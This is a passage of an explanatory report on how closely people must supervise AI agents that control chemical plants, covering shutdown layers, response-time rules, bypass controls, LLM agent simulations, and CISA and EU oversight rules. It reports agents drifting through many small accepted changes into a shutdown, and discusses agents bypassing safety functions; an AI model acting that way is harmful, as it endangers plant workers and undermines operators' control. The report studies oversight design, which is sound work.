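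According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, remote assistants need training and must be able to immobilise a car. They also need a driving licence, which can be foreign, so they can work outside the United States. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour working period. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, even though fatigue can make people's decisions worse without making them noticeably slower.

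The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, hours or operating area. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. Limiting fleet size is a practical response to a company with too few remote workers, because a smaller fleet sends them fewer requests. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the state's Public Utilities Commission has not changed its separate requirements for driverless taxis.

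Companies must also report *immobilizations*, including how long each one lasted and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or involved several of their cars at once. Until now, the DMV had learned of such cases from news reports and social media. A stop in a traffic lane counts as an immobilization only if the car can't continue by itself and someone has to retrieve it or drive it. The 63 cars that people retrieved during the blackout would probably count, but a taxi that blocked a lane for 15 minutes, received its confirmation and drove away would not.

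## AI agents that control industrial plants

An AI agent that controls part of a chemical plant usually works alongside operators who staff a control room day and night, whereas a driverless taxi that stops to ask for help may have to wait for a remote worker. The plant usually also has a separate system that shuts the process down without the operators' approval. How closely people need to supervise the agent depends on how fast the process can go wrong and on which problems the shutdown system would still catch.

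### Control, alarms and shutdown

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe three layers that are meant to prevent an accident:

1. The *basic process control system* adjusts valves and pumps to keep levels, temperatures and pressures near chosen values, called *set points*.
2. If a measurement drifts too far, an alarm tells an operator to find the cause and correct it.
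3. If that doesn't work, a *safety instrumented system* with its own sensors, logic and valves brings the process to a safe state, usually by shutting it down.

The layers help only if they don't fail together. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a faulty level gauge kept the high-level alarm from sounding while a tank was filling. A separate switch should then have shut off the flow, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion. The official investigation found that nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold the switch's test lever in the working position.

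IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. The current version of its main part is the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment (IEC catalogue, 2026). The standard requires that neither the ordinary control system nor its link to the safety system can impair a safety function. An AI agent normally acts on the plant through the ordinary control system, so this requirement limits the damage the agent can do.

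### When an operator's response counts as protection

IEC 61511 defines *process safety time* as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the safety function doesn't act. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it from the point at which the alarm sounds:

$$\text{process safety time} = \frac{\text{dangerous value} - \text{alarm value}}{\text{rate of change}}$$

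In one example, a distillation column has a pressure alarm at 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. If a blocked outlet made the pressure rise by 0.4 bar a minute (a rate invented for illustration), the process safety time, from the alarm to the design limit, would be 11 minutes. The time budget for responding is shorter because the protective action needs time to work. If cutting off the heat took a minute to stop the rise, someone would have to cut it off within 10 minutes of the alarm.

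An industry guide that Akintoye and Harrow cite recommends giving an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three column faults they simulated developed much faster, so the designers could not count the operator as protection and needed automatic shutdowns.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, use a more detailed test. The time to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it must fit within an allowed response time, which is usually no more than half the process safety time. They set the decision time at 5 minutes for a simple process with a clear alarm and 10 minutes for a complex one. Suppose detection takes 1 minute and the action takes 6:

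| Process safety time | Allowed response time | Simple process, 12 minutes needed | Complex process, 17 minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Counts | Doesn't count |
| 40 minutes | 20 minutes | Counts | Counts |

The 10-minute figure comes from older research on nuclear control rooms, which suggested that operators would diagnose a fault correctly 90% of the time if they had 10 minutes and 99% if they had 40. The factor of one half has less support. Engineers also apply it to automatic shutdowns, and Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls that use a rule of thumb and thinks the factor reflects a judgement about how cautious to be.

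Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 alarms. Operators took between 2.2 and 7.0 minutes on average, depending on the alarm, and always finished within the allowed 10 to 30 minutes. But the testers handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice it among others. In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. The UK-based Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. Before the 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes.

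Even a valid operator response can be credited with only a limited reduction in risk. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that operator action typically fails one in 10 times it is needed, and one in 100 at best. If an owner claims that an operator's response cuts the risk by a factor of more than 10, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the response as part of a safety instrumented system, which must meet the stricter requirements of IEC 61511.

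Bridges and colleagues add two restrictions that would also make sense for AI agents. First, an operator whose mistake caused a problem can't count as protection against it, because whatever caused the mistake may still be affecting them. By the same reasoning, if an agent raises a set point and the pressure climbs, the owner shouldn't rely on that agent to notice. Second, a response doesn't count as protection if it requires diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before.

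### Why an unnecessary shutdown is dangerous

Shutting down a plant usually makes it safe in the end, but shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks. Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that process-safety incidents are concentrated in these two phases. Vessels heat up or cool down, flows are far from normal, and operators carry out many steps by hand. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit.

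One shutdown can also trigger others. In a refinery project described in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), losing steam from one part of the site could have caused a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere.

Engineers reduce spurious shutdowns by installing three sensors and shutting down only when at least two of them detect danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false reading at a given moment, and the sensors fail independently. The chance that at least two do so together is

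$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. The arrangement reduces missed demands in the same way, because one dead sensor can't prevent a shutdown. It helps much less if the same dirt or calibration error affects all three.

Operators can also catch a false alarm by checking other instruments. This is a reason to let them respond first when the process safety time is long enough, provided they can't prevent or delay the automatic shutdown if they are wrong.

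### Switching off a shutdown function

Sometimes workers have to bypass a shutdown function while the plant is running, for example to test or repair a sensor. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, quotes the relevant clauses of IEC 61511. His employer, Schneider Electric, sells software for managing bypasses, but the clauses themselves are clear:

- The design must minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present.
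- Key locks, passwords or similar means must prevent unauthorised use.
- The plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough.
- Operators must have instructions for before and during the bypass, and must know how long it may last.

A note to the standard suggests enforcing the time limit automatically and restricting how many bypasses can be active at once, but it doesn't require either.

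The consultant Ed Marszal says in a podcast from his company, Kenexis, that the time limit for a repair should match the repair time engineers assumed when they calculated the function's reliability. They often assume 72 hours, which he says was chosen so that a sensor that fails at 5:30 on a Friday evening can wait for Monday's day shift.

One 72-hour bypass a year disables the function for 0.8% of the time. That is most of the limit if the function is allowed to fail in no more than one demand in 100, but it matters much less if the limit is one in 10.

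When no other device can do the same job, a person usually has to replace the bypassed function. Marszal recommends specifying which measurement the person watches, the value at which they act and what they do, and then checking that they have enough time. Often they won't, because the process is too fast for an operator. In the column example, an operator who needs 12 minutes can't replace a shutdown that must happen within 11. If the owner ran the column more gently, so that the pressure would rise a third as fast, the process safety time would be 33 minutes and the operator's response would count as a replacement.

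Engineers can also *force* a signal, for instance by fixing a level reading at 50% regardless of the tank's actual level. Marszal reads the standard as allowing this only for maintenance, under written procedures and access controls.

An AI agent should not have permission to bypass or force anything. Elliott prefers software bypasses to key switches, partly because software records who used a bypass and when. But if an agent is connected to the control system, a key switch has the advantage that software cannot turn it.

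### How much authority to give an agent

An agent can have very different powers within these layers:

| What the agent may do | How people control it | What happens if nobody responds | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend an action | Consent gate | The process continues as it was | An operator follows bad advice or approves it unread |
| Change set points within limits | People choose the limits in advance and can override changes | The change stays in force | Many small changes add up to a large one |
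| Stop equipment | Consent gate or veto window, if there is time | Depends on which gate the designer chose | A spurious stop spreads to other units |

An agent that only recommends actions adds the least risk, but its advice may arrive too late to use. If the operator needs 12 minutes to respond and the agent takes 3 minutes to produce a diagnosis, waiting for the diagnosis is worthwhile only if it saves the operator at least 3 minutes of work.

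An agent that changes set points can act sooner. The most important human decision is then how to limit those changes, and people make it before anything has gone wrong. Suppose an agent may change the feed to a reactor by up to 2% of its normal value each minute. An operator who looks away for 10 minutes could come back to find the feed 20% off, even though every change was within the limit. A second limit that requires an operator's review once the total change reaches, say, 5% would prevent this without making the agent ask before every step.

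An agent that can stop equipment could be useful when it detects a fault before any fixed limit is reached. It should be able to request a shutdown but never prevent or delay one, as UK reactor operators may start a safety system early but not defeat it. Because a stop can be dangerous, an operator should have time to veto the agent's request if the process safety time is long enough. If that time is too short, the safety instrumented system should already be handling the fault.

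### From a model's output to a valve

Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested an agent that changes set points on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare controllers. The agent uses a language model that reasons at length before answering. In one run, a change in the composition of the raw materials slowly pushed up the reactor pressure:

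1. At 2.9 hours, a pressure alarm activated the agent. Software gave the model a summary of the alarm, the trends, and how long the plant had before it reached each limit.
2. The model could try out an action in a simulator. It then had to choose one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action. It chose to switch on control loops that correct the mix of raw materials. It had no way to command a valve directly.
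3. Separate checking software compared the proposal with fixed rules, such as how far a set point may move and how soon after the last change.
4. The checking software also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It would have rejected the action if it was likely to cause a shutdown that doing nothing would avoid. After a rejection, the model may revise its proposal once.
5. At 2.95 hours, three minutes after the alarm, the action took effect. The ordinary controllers, which update every 36 seconds, then moved the valves.

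No person approved the action. In a working plant, a consent gate would fit best between the fourth and fifth steps, so operators see only proposals that have passed the checks. If the operator took 15 minutes to answer, the software should repeat the checks before acting.

The agent would have had time to ask the operator for approval. Without the agent, this disturbance shut the plant down at about 6 hours, roughly 3 hours after the alarm. A 15-minute wait would have used less than a tenth of those 3 hours. Speed was therefore not a good reason to leave the operator out in this case, although approving the action might still be a poor use of the operator's attention.

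The simulation also assumed the same three-minute delay for every decision, no matter how long the model actually took to respond. The results therefore don't show how the agent would perform if its online service became slow or unavailable.

### What the agents did in simulated emergencies

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each. In five scenarios the basic controls were enough on their own, in five the plant would shut down with only those controls, and in three they couldn't make a requested change in the product. A run counted as a success if the plant stayed within its safety limits for 48 hours without shutting down.

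| Controller | Successful runs out of 39 | Named the right cause at least once | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls only | 24 | Not applicable | None |
| Basic controls with expert-designed extra loops | 39 | Not applicable | None |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | $0.67 |
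| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

The agents did much better than the basic controls but no better than the expert-designed loops, which the agents could switch on themselves. A simple table of rules with the same options kept the plant running just as well as the agents did, but it was worse at diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the cause in all 15 runs where the basic controls would have failed, and the table identified it in two. A correct diagnosis could help operators decide what to repair, but these runs don't show that it makes the plant safer. The runs also don't include faults for which nobody had prepared a response, where reasoning should matter most.

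Fifteen successes in 15 runs is also weak evidence by the standards of plant safety. Even if the runs are treated as independent, which is generous because they repeat five scenarios, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 18%. On this evidence alone, engineers could not credit the agent with even the reliability they assume for a trained operator, who fails about once in 10 demands.

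The checks contributed little to the best result. When Alhazmi removed them, Sonnet-5 at high effort still succeeded in all 39 runs. He concludes that the model made the decisions itself and that the checks are a separate layer of protection, which seems right. But the checks missed the failures in the three runs, out of 156 with an agent, that ended in a shutdown. In each one, the agent made a series of changes that looked acceptable individually.

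In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 misread a disturbance that would have corrected itself. It cut production, switched on extra loops and moved set points until a vessel drained and the plant shut down at 16.5 hours. Operators would have had hours to notice, but someone approving the changes one at a time might well have accepted each one, as the checking software did.

In total, the four agents intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which no action was needed, and only one of those interventions had serious consequences. An operator who had to approve each intervention might soon stop reading the requests, since nearly all would be harmless. It would be better to make the agent intervene less often and to show the operator the whole sequence of changes and its effect on the plant.

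An agent can also fail to act because the summary it receives omits information it needs. When the summary didn't state how far the product was from its target, Sonnet-5 ignored a requested change in all three runs of one scenario. Once the software reported the gap, the model corrected it every time. An approval step would not have caught the failure, because the agent didn't propose an action.

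### Other experiments and a working gas plant

Tests on real equipment have been small. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reports physical experiments with language-model agents on laboratory systems that change slowly and have few interacting parts. The paper identifies reliance on outside companies' models as a barrier where safety or fast response matters. Tests on slow equipment don't reveal problems with response time, because a model that takes 30 seconds to answer can still control a heater that takes several minutes to warm up.

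*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that receive events from a production system and respond with control commands. It tests whether extra training makes the commands more accurate, and human evaluators rate the agents' reason for each command from 1 to 5. A high rating shows that the reason sounds plausible, but not that the command would arrive in time or that an operator would have caught a bad one.

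Most agents now running large plants use a different kind of AI. Google gave software control of data-centre cooling in 2018, and in 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa had an AI system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. On 29 October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several such agents were working at Fadhili, a gas plant owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to control the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas.

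Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's control system. It then introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). In early results, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases. It also used about 5% less electricity and needed less manual intervention (Cook, *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant*, 2025).

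The companies reported these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The figures are evidence that agents can run a unit efficiently in normal conditions, but efficiency is weak evidence of how agents respond to a serious fault. Operators who do less manual work could also be less practised when they have to take over.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers *operational technology* (OT), the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

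The agencies' strongest statement, in a table of risks, is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. Elsewhere they define safety as physical safety, so the warning isn't about cybersecurity.

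The phrase "almost certainly" leaves room for exceptions, and the guidance doesn't define a safety decision. Shutting down a reactor is clearly one. Alhazmi's agent works one layer below the shutdown system and changes set points to keep the pressure from reaching the shutdown limit. If the agent is there to prevent dangerous pressure, its choices are hard to describe as anything but safety decisions, though an owner could call them ordinary control. A sensible reading of the guidance would let a language model try to prevent a shutdown, as long as nobody counts on the model when deciding how reliable the shutdown system must be.

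CISA recommends that owners "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, though it does not recommend a ban. Its two reasons, safety concerns and delays, call for different remedies. A person may improve a decision but will almost always make it slower. If the AI is already too slow for the process, the remedy is to use conventional controls, because an approval step would add to the delay.

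CISA also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is updating the control logic, CISA suggests bringing in a person when the process crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor disagrees or when the plant changes state. This is more practical than asking the operator about everything, because it reserves their attention for unusual situations, but it works only if the threshold leaves enough time to act. In the column example, bringing in the operator at 0.9 bar would be too late, but doing so an hour earlier, when the outlet first began to clog, might leave enough time.

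Under the guidance, owners should keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and set performance levels below which the AI hands over. This is essential, but the conventional controls may not be able to handle the fault either. In all 15 of Alhazmi's runs with a serious fault, the plant shut down under the basic controls. Falling back during such a fault would therefore probably end in a shutdown, which is safe enough if the shutdown system works, but the plant must then be restarted, with all the risks that involves. CISA notes that operators may lose manual skills if they rely on AI, so owners who count on manual control also have to make sure operators practise it.

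### When approval is fast enough to help

The test for an operator's alarm response also applies to approving an agent's actions. Suppose an operator needs 1 minute to notice a request, 5 to understand it and 1 to check another instrument, and the agent's action then takes 3 minutes to work, for a total of 10 minutes. If this total may use at most half of the process safety time, approval makes sense only when the process safety time is at least 20 minutes. The agent's own processing time comes on top of that. If the process leaves less time, owners have to rely on the limits they set in advance.

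If an operator doesn't respond to an agent's request, the default should depend on the direction of the change. Reducing the feed to an overheating reactor usually makes it safer, so the agent could go ahead unless an operator cancels. Increasing the feed to raise production should wait for approval, because the delay costs only money. Designers must determine which direction is safer for each set point, since reducing a flow can also be dangerous. Cutting the flow through a furnace, for example, can overheat its tubes. An operator responsible for several agents could also face a backlog of requests like the one that stranded driverless taxis, which makes it more important that few requests need an answer.

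### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs that something is wrong, and ignore, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and use. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no response time.

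Many AI agents that control plants may not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants in general. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. As adopted in 2024, the act defined safety components to include those whose failure endangers people or property. An agent installed only to save steam might meet that definition if a bad set point could cause an accident, although its maker would probably argue that the shutdown system prevents this.

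The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The regulation also gave machinery its own route. Engineers may have a third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, before the duties apply. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date, and an IEC draft clarifies how the standard applies to AI.

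Stopping an agent safely is harder than stopping a press, because the plant keeps running with the settings the agent left. In Alhazmi's hardest scenario, Sonnet-5 at high effort switched on the loops that correct the raw materials and cut production in stages to compensate for the disturbance it predicted in the vessel levels. If an operator had pressed stop after the first step, the disturbance would have continued without the production cuts meant to contain it. A maker therefore has to decide which settings the plant should return to after a stop, and test the stop button partway through a sequence as well as when the plant is running steadily.
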